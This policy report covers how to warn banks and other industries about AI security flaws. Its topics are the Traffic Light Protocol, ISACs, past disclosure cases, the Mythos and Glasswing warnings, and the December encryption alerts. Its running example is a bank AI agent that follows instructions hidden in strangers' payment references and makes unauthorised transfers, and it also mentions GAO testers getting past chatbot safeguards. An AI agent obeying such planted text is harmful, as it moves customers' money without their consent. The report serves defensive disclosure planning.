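Sharing on request, as *ADVERSA* does, lets more people check the work, but it leaves one person to decide who counts as a genuine researcher, and that person may change jobs or stop answering e-mails. A coordinator or a public body such as AISI could instead hold the material and rerun the test whenever a maker releases a new model. Readers would still have to trust the tester, but they would not depend only on the finder, who wants the attack to look important, or the maker, who wants it to look unimportant.

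## How can an industry be warned without informing attackers?

A sector-wide warning will probably reach some attackers, so the sender should give the full details only to the people who can fix the flaw. Most firms only need to know which product has the flaw, how to spot an attack and what to do in the meantime. Leaving out the working attack harms them most when their only defence is to recognise an attack.

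### From a closed briefing to a press statement

The table runs from the narrowest channel to the widest.

| Channel | Sender | Recipients | Detail it can carry | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed briefing | The finder, the supplier or a government agency | A few named people | Everything, including a demonstration | Few firms hear it |
| ISAC bulletin | The ISAC's analysts, often using a member's report | Member firms | The general method, signs of attack and steps to take | Non-members hear nothing, and a large membership may leak |
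| Supervisor's letter | A regulator | Every firm it supervises | What firms must do, with little about the attack | It may come late, and it misses suppliers the regulator doesn't supervise |
| Government alert | A cybersecurity agency | Anyone | Affected products, signs of attack and mitigations | Attackers read it, and busy firms may not |
| Press statement | Any of the above | The public | The existence of the flaw and basic advice | Reports may exaggerate it, and nobody can take it back |

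People at a closed briefing can ask questions and see proof. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes new councils where US officials and infrastructure operators can discuss emerging threats. But a security chief who can't repeat what she heard may struggle to persuade her colleagues to switch off a service that customers like.

In 1998, a US presidential directive encouraged critical industries to form information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), and the one for finance, FS-ISAC, opened the next year. An ISAC can pass on a bank's report anonymously, so the bank can warn its rivals without revealing that it was robbed. Many ISACs charge for membership, which may deter the smallest firms.

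Only the supervisor can make firms act. But supervisors often publish their letters, so a letter about the payment-reference weakness shouldn't contain anything unsafe to make public.

Government alerts are free and reach everyone, but an agency needs enough staff to write them. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share information about attacks. He said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was issuing fewer alerts, and he blamed cuts in staff and funding.

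The more firms receive a warning, the more likely it is to leak, even if each firm is very trustworthy. If each firm independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one of n firms does so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 4% for 40 firms, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but any small chance would produce a similar pattern. Someone warning 40 banks can reasonably hope to keep the secret for a few weeks, but should assume that attackers will read a message sent to an entire national industry.

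### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security staff mark warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that show how widely recipients may share the information. FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to security incidents, maintains the protocol. The 2022 version has four labels, one of which has a stricter form.

If 40 banks had bought an agent with the payment-reference weakness from the same supplier, a warning might move through the labels as follows.

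| Label | Who may see the information | Day | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | 1 | The finder shows the message that works to the supplier's engineers and two ISAC analysts |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | 3 | The 40 banks learn which agent has the weakness and how to turn off transfers |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | 5 | Security companies receive the notice and pass it to the small banks they protect |
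| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | 10 | All banks in the ISAC learn that other suppliers' agents may have the same weakness |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | 35 | The finder and supplier publish the weakness, its success rate and the mitigations |

Each step needs a new document, because a message that is safe to send to two analysts may not be safe to send to 5,000 banks. The wording of the attack stays under TLP:RED even after the public notice appears. Recipients can't relax a label themselves, so a bank that wants to share more widely has to ask the source.

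The labels can be awkward for small banks. FIRST uses "clients" to mean those who receive security services from an organisation. If a contractor runs a bank's agent, the contractor is the bank's supplier rather than its client, so on a strict reading the bank can't forward an AMBER notice to the only company that can switch off transfers. The sender can avoid this by including permission in the notice.

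The protocol has no legal force of its own. Someone who ignores a label may lose the sender's trust, but usually faces no other penalty unless a contract applies.

### What to put in a warning

The notice to the 40 banks on day 3 could be quite short:

- **Affected product:** Versions 3 and 4 of the agent, wherever it can both read payment references and make transfers. Nobody has tested other suppliers' agents yet.
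- **Problem:** The agent may follow instructions that a stranger has written in a payment reference. In tests on 2 March, it made an unauthorised transfer in 12 of 200 attempts.
- **Signs of attack:** A small payment from a stranger, followed by a transfer to a new payee that the customer didn't request. Failed transfers of this kind also count.
- **What to do now:** Turn off transfers by the agent, or make customers approve each one outside the chat.
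- **Next update:** Noon on 10 March, or sooner if thieves start using the weakness.

If the notice leaks, its mention of payment references will give thieves a strong hint. The sender could write "text from outsiders" instead, but banks would then have to restrict many more functions and wouldn't know which transfers to look at. Because a remedy is available immediately, the more specific wording seems worth the risk.

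A bank can plan if the warning gives the date of the next update. It may be willing to turn off transfers for a week, but not to keep them off indefinitely when nobody follows up on the warning.

Signs of attack are harder to describe for an AI flaw than for most software attacks. CISA runs a system that automatically sends these signs between computers. A typical sign might be a malicious website or activity by a known attacker, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). A bank's computers can block a website as soon as they receive its address, but a thief can endlessly reword an instruction to an AI agent. Describing what the agent does after a successful attack is therefore more useful.

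Some public warnings leave out so much that firms can't use them for defence. In spring 2026 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that all four gave information usable in an attack within 12 hours of testing. GAO withheld the prompts and methods, and didn't identify individual platforms in its detailed findings. These omissions were sensible in a report meant to inform Congress about explosives and attacks on the electrical grid. But a bank that uses one of these models would learn only that the model's safeguards can fail, not what to change.

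### Three software cases

Three well-known software flaws show how warnings involving many companies can go wrong. In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. An attacker could use the flaw to send people who typed their bank's address to a fake site. Sixteen experts met secretly at Microsoft in March, and many makers of DNS software released patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky planned to withhold the details until a talk on 6 August to give operators time to install the patches.

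The details stayed secret until the patches were out, but for only 13 of the 29 days after that. Some experts publicly doubted that the flaw was new, so Kaminsky briefed a few of them in private, including Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano. On 21 July another researcher published a good guess at the details, and Matasano mistakenly posted a confirmation. It quickly withdrew the post, but copies had spread, and working attack code appeared within days. Kaminsky needed the sceptics' support to persuade operators to install the patch, so briefing them was understandable, but it might have been safer to ask one or two independent experts to vouch for him before the announcement.

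Meltdown and Spectre, the processor flaws mentioned earlier, involved a larger group and a much longer wait. Google's Project Zero told the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws on 1 June 2017. Large cloud companies and operating-system developers joined them over the following months, and the group planned to publish on 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux, whose developers work in public, and press reports forced publication on 3 January, after seven months of secrecy.

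Many of those left out were badly prepared. Smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws from the news and exchanged information among themselves. CERT/CC hadn't heard in advance either, and in its first public note it advised people to replace their processors, which it soon removed. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. Intel said it had seen no sign of attacks. Those customers may have had work to do on the fix, but the choice made a country's advance warning depend on Intel's commercial relationships.

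Log4Shell was different because nobody knew whom to warn. On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud division privately reported the flaw in the logging component Log4j to its volunteer developers, who prepared a fix in a public code repository. Details spread on 9 December, a day before the developers announced the patched version, and security companies later found attacks from as early as 1 December. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reports that the flaw left hundreds of millions of devices vulnerable. Most of their owners did not know they used Log4j, because it came inside other products.

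China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry about a vulnerability it had found. The company had followed normal practice by telling the developers first. A finder may therefore face demands for early notice from a government that the other recipients don't trust with the information.

An AI flaw such as the payment-reference weakness might affect several makers, as the DNS flaw did. It might also affect firms that don't know which model runs inside a product they bought, as with Log4Shell. The finder can keep the first group small by including only people who can fix the flaw or tell others how to contain it. But being small or foreign isn't a good reason to leave a bank out once there is a mitigation it could use. An ISAC can ask supervisors and trade associations to forward the notice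 to non-members, and banks with foreign branches can help get the notice to ISACs abroad.

### Whether firms act on warnings

Two experiments suggest that direct warnings help but leave most recipients exposed. In April 2014, about three weeks after the public learned of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues e-mailed the operators of computers that were still vulnerable, choosing at random which to contact first. About 40% of that group patched within days, compared with 27% of those not yet e-mailed. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) is good evidence that direct warnings help even when a flaw has been widely publicised.

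Frank Li and colleagues compared different kinds of message in *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016). Detailed messages sent straight to the people responsible for a network worked best, leading an extra 11% of contacts to fix the problem, though most contacts still did nothing. Warnings sent through national response teams were less effective. This suggests that withholding detail and relying on intermediaries would make a warning less effective. However, the detail that helped was about the problem and how to fix it, which a warning can include without a working attack.

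These experiments used unsolicited e-mails, which may look like spam. A bank might take a notice from its ISAC or supervisor more seriously. In 2023, CISA sent 1,754 notices to organisations with devices open to ransomware (attacks that lock up data until the victim pays). It reported that the owners had patched, protected or disconnected 852 of the devices (49%). There was no comparison group, so some owners might have acted without a notice.

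Firms may also act once and then stop. In October 2022, ten months after Log4Shell became public, the security company Tenable found that 72% of the organisations it examined were still vulnerable. Tenable sells tools that find such flaws, and a large organisation may count as vulnerable because of a single forgotten copy. But finding every copy took a lot of work. One US government department told a federal review board that it had spent 33,000 hours responding to Log4Shell.

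Staff who have just spent weeks on one warning may not welcome the next, particularly if it is vague. From 2002 the US Department of Homeland Security announced the risk of terrorism as one of five colours. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour, and the department dropped the system in 2011. In August 2004 the department issued a more specific warning, which named financial buildings in New York, New Jersey and Washington. The buildings' owners knew that they should act, though much of the intelligence turned out to be several years old.

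Recipients can only pay attention to so many warnings, so a sender should save urgent notices for weaknesses they can act on this week and put the rest in a regular bulletin. It should also announce when a danger has passed, because otherwise careful banks keep adding restrictions and less careful ones learn to ignore the notices.

### The US information-sharing law

Companies that warn one another may worry that a customer will sue them, or that regulators will treat cooperation between rivals as a breach of competition law. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other, provided they remove personal information. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), the public can't obtain the shared information through freedom-of-information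 requests, and regulators can't use it against the companies.

The Act protects sharing, but according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it doesn't require anyone to share or to act on what they receive. A bank that ignores the payment-reference notice doesn't break this law, though its supervisor may still object.

The Act doesn't mention AI, but it covers methods of defeating a security control, including those that get a legitimate user to help unwittingly. The payment-reference weakness fits that description fairly well. A jailbreak that only makes a model write scam e-mails fits less well, because the Act is about protecting computer systems and the data in them. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need for AI, but he would like Congress to update them.

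The Act's future is uncertain. It originally ran for ten years, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. It lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that the February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date. Companies that shared information during the lapses may therefore have been protected, but they couldn't count on it at the time.

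In early December 2026 the Act was still in force but due to expire on the 11th. The House of Representatives had passed an annual defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* explains. The Senate's version does not extend it, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include limits on officials' contacts with social media companies about speech.

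The defence bill itself was in doubt, and Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that negotiators might attach it to a temporary funding bill. Congress extended the Act through a similar bill in September, so another short renewal seemed most likely. A longer one may be easier in 2027, when Democrats will control the Senate and Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, will chair Paul's committee.

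It is hard to tell how much the uncertainty has harmed sharing. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", but that the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share. He mostly sees companies that already share, so he is better placed to judge changes among them than whether others have been discouraged. Experts consulted for GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge and, according to Bureaucracy Times, linked companies' reluctance to share information about AI tools to uncertainty over liability.

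A separate US rule will require many companies in critical industries to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. The rule won't require a bank to report a weakness that nobody has exploited, so early warnings will still depend on voluntary sharing.

### The proposed AI-ISAC

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical industries. It is unclear whether the AI-ISAC had started work by December 2026. Such a body could help warn firms about the payment-reference weakness, because banks are unlikely to be the only firms whose agents read text from strangers. An insurer's agent might read claims letters, for example. FS-ISAC wouldn't normally warn a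 hospital or an airline.

The government has opened a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which it announced in July 2026. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it, and AI companies, security firms and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. It checks reports of software vulnerabilities found by AI, removes duplicates and helps get the vulnerabilities fixed. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says that it passes the reports to software makers through VINCE, which can also receive FLARE-AI's reports. Gold Eagle is mainly for ordinary software flaws, so it may not cover a weakness in how a bank's AI agent responds to text.

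Gold Eagle also depends on the 2015 Act. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that industry associations told House leaders a lapse would put the programme "fundamentally at risk". The associations were arguing for an extension, but they attributed this claim to the administration.

Responsibility for any AI-ISAC may be hard to settle too. The Action Plan chose CISA's parent department to lead it, but CISA has no place on the White House's new AI task force, Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. Experts told him that CISA's absence could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure operators. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage those operators to report vulnerabilities and attacks without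 fear of legal consequences. Until those arrangements are clearer, someone with a warning for several industries would have to contact each industry's ISAC separately, or ask CERT/CC to help.

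## What happened when banks were warned about AI?

Warnings about AI led at least some banks to spend more on security, but little public evidence shows how much safer this made them. The 2024 and 2025 warnings were about cloned voices and faked identity documents, which defeat specific checks that a bank can replace. The 2026 warnings were mostly about AI systems that find flaws in ordinary software, and supervisors could do little more than tell banks to do familiar security work much faster.

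### Cloned voices and faked documents

In October 2024 the New York State Department of Financial Services published guidance on AI for the firms it regulates, which include many banks and insurers. It advised them to confirm people's identity in ways that deepfakes (synthetic voices, pictures or videos of real people) can't imitate, such as a physical security key, and to avoid relying on voice, video or text messages. The guidance explained how the department's existing cybersecurity rules applied to AI and added no new requirements.

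FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, sent banks a more specific alert in November 2024. Since 2023, banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes, often faked identity documents that criminals used to open accounts. FinCEN listed nine warning signs, including a customer using third-party webcam software during a live identity check. It also asked banks to include a set phrase in their suspicious activity reports so that it could find and count these cases. Fraudsters could read the alert too, but some signs are hard to avoid, since a fraudster may need the webcam software to show the fake.

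In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to bankers and regulators at a Federal Reserve conference. He said AI had completely defeated voice authentication, and that it terrified him that some financial institutions still accepted a customer's voice as authorisation to move a lot of money. Attackers learned nothing from the speech that they couldn't have read elsewhere, since a journalist had already used a clone of his voice to get past his own bank's check. The obvious remedy was for banks to stop relying on voice checks, so the speech passes the test given earlier if it persuaded even one bank to do so.

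Nobody appears to have published a count of banks using voice login before and after these warnings, so it is unclear how many acted on them. The clearest change in New York came from a rule that the department adopted in 2023, before its AI guidance. Since November 2025, the rule has generally required firms to use at least two kinds of proof before letting someone into their systems. A voice can still count as one of them, so a thief with a cloned voice may pass one of the checks at a bank that complies with the rule.

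### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the Mythos 5 model involved in the June suspension. According to Anthropic, the model had found many serious vulnerabilities that software makers didn't know about, some of them decades old, and could combine several into one attack. Anthropic kept the model from the public and started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

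The project resembled coordinated disclosure, except that Anthropic gave defenders early notice of a capability instead of a single flaw. Access was by invitation, and the first participants were a small group of American technology, security, financial and open-source organisations, according to Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026). JPMorgan was among them, but most other banks were left out, including the smaller American ones and, at first, banks outside the United States.

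A bank without access still benefits when a participant fixes software that everyone uses, such as an operating system. It gets no such help with programs its own staff wrote, and banks have many of these, some running on decades-old computers. It also can't easily find out how its defences would hold up against an attacker who has a model like Mythos. Large European banks already hire outside testers to attack them as real criminals would, and Banco de España wants these testers to be able to imitate such an attacker, but that is hard to do convincingly without access to such a model.

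Spain's central bank therefore called for firms outside the United States to join Glasswing or something similar. The June suspension showed that foreign firms could easily lose access. Reuters' *EZB* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not offer its most capable models to selected foreign users again until the start of July. A European bank that relied on either model for patching would have been without it for almost three weeks.

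Banks can also benefit through their suppliers. The European Central Bank (ECB) noted in November that large IT providers often have privileged access to the most capable models and know how to use them. Outsourcing to such a provider could make a bank safer, but most of these companies are based outside the European Union, so the bank would depend even more on decisions made elsewhere.

### From a private meeting to a letter with a deadline

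The first official warning came in April, when the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large American banks, reportedly to make sure they knew about Mythos and were taking precautions. They were a sensible audience for an urgent message because a chief executive can move money and staff within a day. But the warning left out thousands of smaller banks, which had to wait for a public notice.

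FS-ISAC, the ISAC for finance, soon published an advisory. ABA Banking Journal's *FS-ISAC releases advisory on hardening cybersecurity from AI* (2026) reported on 20 April that it contained nine recommendations, including "aggressively" fixing known weaknesses and starting to strengthen the outer defences of firms' networks. FS-ISAC wrote that traditional assumptions about managing vulnerabilities "no longer hold". It later issued a second advisory, about suppliers. Publishing the first advisory openly let banks that don't pay for membership read it, and carried little risk because the advisory described a general danger that Anthropic had already announced.

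An Australian regulator also wrote to the financial firms it supervises. In May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI (the most capable models) and cyber resilience. A British industry group followed in June with guidance for firms, marked TLP:CLEAR so that anyone could share it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial rules among large economies, received a briefing on Mythos in May. In August its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, raised the risk in a letter to the G20 governments.

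The table gives the main public notices whose advice is easiest to compare.

| Date in 2026 | Sender and audience | Main message | Action requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 April | FS-ISAC, to financial firms | AI has made the usual approach to vulnerabilities outdated | Fix known weaknesses and strengthen outer defences |
| 22 June | Cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries, to leaders of organisations | AI is making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated | Expose fewer systems and install patches sooner |
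| 7 July | European Systemic Risk Board, to the EU and its financial system | Frontier AI could cause system-wide cyber trouble | Build European expertise and coordinate the response |
| 7 July | ECB, to the heads of about 110 banks | Attackers will have less time to wait between finding a flaw and using it | Submit an action plan by 31 October |
| 1 December | UK Prudential Regulation Authority, to banks and insurers | Frontier AI may threaten encryption | Prepare contingency plans |
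| 2 December | Three US agencies, to industry and government | AI companies have made discoveries affecting some encryption | Speed up upgrades |

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, made the June appeal in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for dangers to the EU's whole financial system, warned that the leading AI companies are outside the EU, a problem that no single bank can fix.

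The ECB made the most detailed demands. In the letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) asked each bank's chief executive for a plan with named responsibilities, resources and dates. Claudia Buch chairs the ECB's supervisory board, so banks can't treat her request as optional. In the short term, she wanted them to install patches faster, get better at detecting attacks and check that suppliers could keep up, starting with systems connected to the internet. Over a longer period, they were to replace outdated technology and practise recovering from attacks. She told them to assume that attackers would sometimes get past the outer defences.

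Buch also gave the banks time to do this. The ECB postponed an annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider delaying other supervisory work. Extra time is a useful part of a warning because the staff who fill in a supervisor's questionnaire may also have to organise the patching.

The ECB could safely publish the letter because it named no vulnerable product and described no attack. It gave banks until 31 October, almost seven months after the Mythos announcement, to submit a plan, which they would then have to carry out. That deadline suits the replacement of old computers, but it would be far too late for a weakness such as the one in payment references, for which a bank needs a notice it can act on the same day.

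### How good was the evidence?

In the spring, Banco de España cautioned that the information then available came from Anthropic's own announcements, that nobody had fully and independently confirmed what Mythos could do, and that the disclosure might partly be a way to position the company in a competitive market. Calling a product too dangerous to release also advertises it. Outsiders had little to check the claim against, because AI makers disclose less than they used to. They met an average of 41% of the requirements on an openness index compiled by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT, down 17 points from 2024.

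Independent tests by AISI answered part of this objection. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (an institution owned by central banks). AISI gives models 95 small tasks in which they must find a planted vulnerability and use it to retrieve a hidden code. On the expert-level tasks, Mythos succeeded 68.6% of the time, more than any earlier model. In a longer, 32-step test, it took over a whole simulated company network in some of its ten attempts, which no model had done before.

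OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a few weeks later. It scored 71.4% on the same expert tasks, too close to Mythos's score to say which model is better, and it also took over the simulated network. Its release meant that the participants in Glasswing had a shorter head start than the careful release of Mythos might suggest, though OpenAI's safeguards may have kept attackers from using everything GPT-5.5 could do. Neither test measures how the models would perform against a bank's real systems, where staff watch for intruders and can respond.

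Attackers may not need a frontier model. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a complete attack uses about 100 million tokens. With Mythos, that would cost $5,000–10,000. Other leading models would cost about a fifth as much, and the cheapest models $50–100.

These figures are for one attempt, but an attacker cares about the cost per success. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is c/p. Suppose, using invented success rates, that Mythos costs $7,500 per attempt and succeeds three times in ten, while a weaker model costs $100 per attempt and succeeds once in 200. A success then costs $25,000 on average with Mythos and $20,000 with the weaker model. However, the weaker model's 199 failures give the bank many chances to notice the attack, which supports the ECB's emphasis on detection. A patient criminal could reduce that risk by spreading the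 attempts over 200 banks.

The doubts therefore apply more to Mythos's special status than to the advice. Buch wrote that the change was not tied to any single tool, and everything she asked for would be useful whether an attacker had a cheap model or no model at all. Banco de España also found no evidence of an immediate threat to the whole financial system. It argued that to pose such a threat, attackers would have to hit many banks, or a supplier many banks use, severely and for a long time. It still recommended preparing, because new technology spreads quickly.

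Shares in several cybersecurity firms fell sharply after the announcement. Aldasoro and colleagues find this surprising, since more danger should bring these firms more customers. Investors may have expected AI to make existing security products obsolete, or to let customers defend themselves without them.

### Flaws fixed, and the cost to banks

Software makers have fixed many more flaws since April. Aldasoro and colleagues report that monthly security fixes for the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the announcement. New CVE entries rated critical rose from about ten a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. These counts also depend on how much software exists and how many people are examining it, and the 2026 CVE figure covers only seven weeks. But the increase is large and consistent with Anthropic's own record of sending thousands of reports to open-source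 projects.

None of this shows what happened inside banks. A fix for Firefox protects a bank's staff only once the bank installs it, and there appear to be no public figures on how quickly banks patched before and after April. The ECB planned to compare the action plans it received and tell banks about common weaknesses. That could eventually give a better picture, although the plans only record what banks intend to do.

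Some banks have clearly spent money. Bank of America reportedly brought in 1,000 contractors. At an invented rate of $150,000 each per year, they would cost $150 million, which one of the largest American banks can afford. A small bank has fewer systems to patch, but it still needs skilled people to patch them, and after a public warning it has to compete with larger banks to hire them. Buch told the European Parliament in July that banks' high profits gave them room to invest, which is probably true of the large lenders she supervises.

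Banks may also spend too little on looking for flaws, because other banks get much of the benefit. Suppose that 40 banks use the same payment program, that searching it for flaws costs £1 million, and that fixing what the search finds would save each bank £100,000. The search would save the banks £4 million in total, but no bank would pay £1 million to save itself £100,000. Aldasoro and colleagues give this as a reason for authorities to coordinate scanning and the sharing of results. It is also a reason to let Glasswing participants tell other banks what they find, which was at issue in the May dispute over the project's confidentiality rules.

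In early December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice-chair for supervision, told a congressional committee that the Fed was working "very closely" with financial firms to understand how they used AI to find and patch vulnerabilities. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that regulators took the threat seriously enough. A week earlier, FinCEN had taken some of its systems offline after an intruder got into part of them.

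### Were there more attacks?

Buch told European legislators that the advice on security had barely changed, but the speed and intensity of attacks on banks had risen considerably in the past year, according to Boursorama's *Une autorité de surveillance britannique exhorte les banques à se préparer*. The ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, said in November that attacks were becoming more frequent and linked this to AI.

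The ECB's figures on serious incidents are less alarming. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports that attackers caused only a small share of the serious cyber incidents at euro zone banks from January 2025 to September 2026, and that most of these did little damage. About a fifth of the incidents began at outside suppliers. Both accounts can be true, because a bank may block most of a growing number of attacks. The period also includes more than a year before Mythos, so a recent increase would be hard to see in the total.

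National counts have the same limitation. Germany's financial regulator received reports of 733 serious IT incidents in 2025, about 70% of them from banks and other lenders. This is a useful baseline, but it includes incidents that no attacker caused. A bank can't tell from these counts whether the danger has grown unless regulators publish later figures that separate attacks from breakdowns. Even those figures might not show whether attackers used AI, because attackers rarely say which tools they used.

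Discussions of the AI threat often mentioned a large theft at the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, which confirmed on 4 November that thieves had taken more than €100 million. *La BCE appelle à renforcer la coopération* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report on the ECB's concerns about AI published by Boursorama, later put the loss at about €120 million. The bank's chairman called the attack unprecedented in its sophistication. But neither he nor the bank publicly attributed it to AI, and a skilled gang could carry out an equally sophisticated attack without it.

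The theft is better evidence for the ECB's concern about suppliers. According to Journal de l'Économie's *Plus de 100 millions d'euros disparus* (2026), the thieves got in through a supplier's platform, sent money from the bank's own account to other banks, and converted it into cryptocurrency. ZachXBT, a cryptocurrency investigator, accused Arkéa of raising the alarm too slowly. He claimed that the thieves laundered more than $30 million that the authorities could otherwise have frozen. If he is right, a prompt warning to other firms could have saved about a quarter of the money, even without any detail about how the thieves got in.

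A bank has a particular reason to keep quiet about an attack. Banco de España cites evidence that customers move money out of banks after cyberattacks, and warns that they may do so even when the bank they choose instead is no safer. A public warning that names a weak bank could therefore harm it before any attack. A private notice through FS-ISAC that leaves out the bank's name avoids this. The ECB has suggested telling customers in general to keep "sufficient cash" in case an attack disrupts their bank. That advice is reasonable when there is no attack, but if the authorities first gave it during one, it could start the withdrawals that banks fear.

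### The December warning about encryption

The last warnings of the year were about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online banking private and proves that a payment instruction is genuine. Banks already expected to replace much of it with what is known as post-quantum cryptography. Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve some problems much faster, and a large enough one could break methods in common use.

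In late November Anthropic published research in which unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind two leading post-quantum standards. It had first shown the results to outside cryptographers and the US government. Anthropic said the attack had no practical effect on today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in the standards. The same weekend, a rumour spread that an American AI company had broken RSA-2048, an older method that banks use widely. Seers reports in *UK watchdog urges banks to prepare for AI-driven cryptography risks* that the rumour appears unfounded.

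On 1 December Katharine Braddick, who heads the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, told members of parliament that she was "very concerned" and that banks and insurers should make contingency plans. The chief executive of Lloyds Bank had said that his bank saw no immediate security problem. The next day the US National Security Agency, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026), the Bank of England told lenders to switch to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible.

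The American statement mentioned financial services among the critical industries. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that it gave no affected systems, technical requirements or timetable, the details a bank would most want. Eight technology companies publicly supported the advice. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of one of them, the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but that he couldn't give all the details yet.

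Withholding the mathematics may have been right if publishing it would have helped attackers before anyone could change their systems. The agencies could still have reduced the confusion by naming some methods that the discoveries did not affect. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, couldn't establish whether the statement referred to Anthropic's research. Separate NSA guidance, mainly for classified and military networks, allows RSA with larger, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. That suggests the NSA doesn't think anyone has broken RSA in general, but banks shouldn't have to infer this from guidance written for someone else. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too wanted businesses to change over quickly.

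Governments were urging banks to adopt new standards days after Anthropic had questioned two of them, which can seem contradictory. But the NSA left those standards unchanged, and a theoretical weakness in a new method is less worrying than the old methods' known weakness against quantum computers. Still, a bank would be wise to build its systems so that it can replace a method without rebuilding them.

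The urgency depends on how long the information has to stay secret. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data in order to read it later. A rule proposed by the mathematician Michele Mosca compares three periods. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the bank needs to change its encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break the present method. The bank is already too late for some of its data if

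x + y > z.

If customer records must stay private for ten years and replacing their encryption takes five, the old encryption has to last at least 15 years. A one-time login code is worthless after a few minutes, so the bank only has to replace the method protecting it before that method breaks. Faster progress in AI would shorten the time until the old encryption breaks, though nobody knows by how much. Banks can compare these times to decide what to protect first, even when a warning doesn't name the affected systems.

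Switzerland's financial regulator said on 3 December that a survey had found financial institutions without action plans or concrete strategies for the change. On the same day Martin Moloney, the FSB's deputy secretary general, said it was "not obvious or clear" how regulators would develop the tools to keep banks safe. He explained that governments treat the matter as a national security issue and may disagree about what to do, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn*. A bank that operates in several countries could therefore receive conflicting instructions about the same encryption.

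## When is a public demonstration justified?

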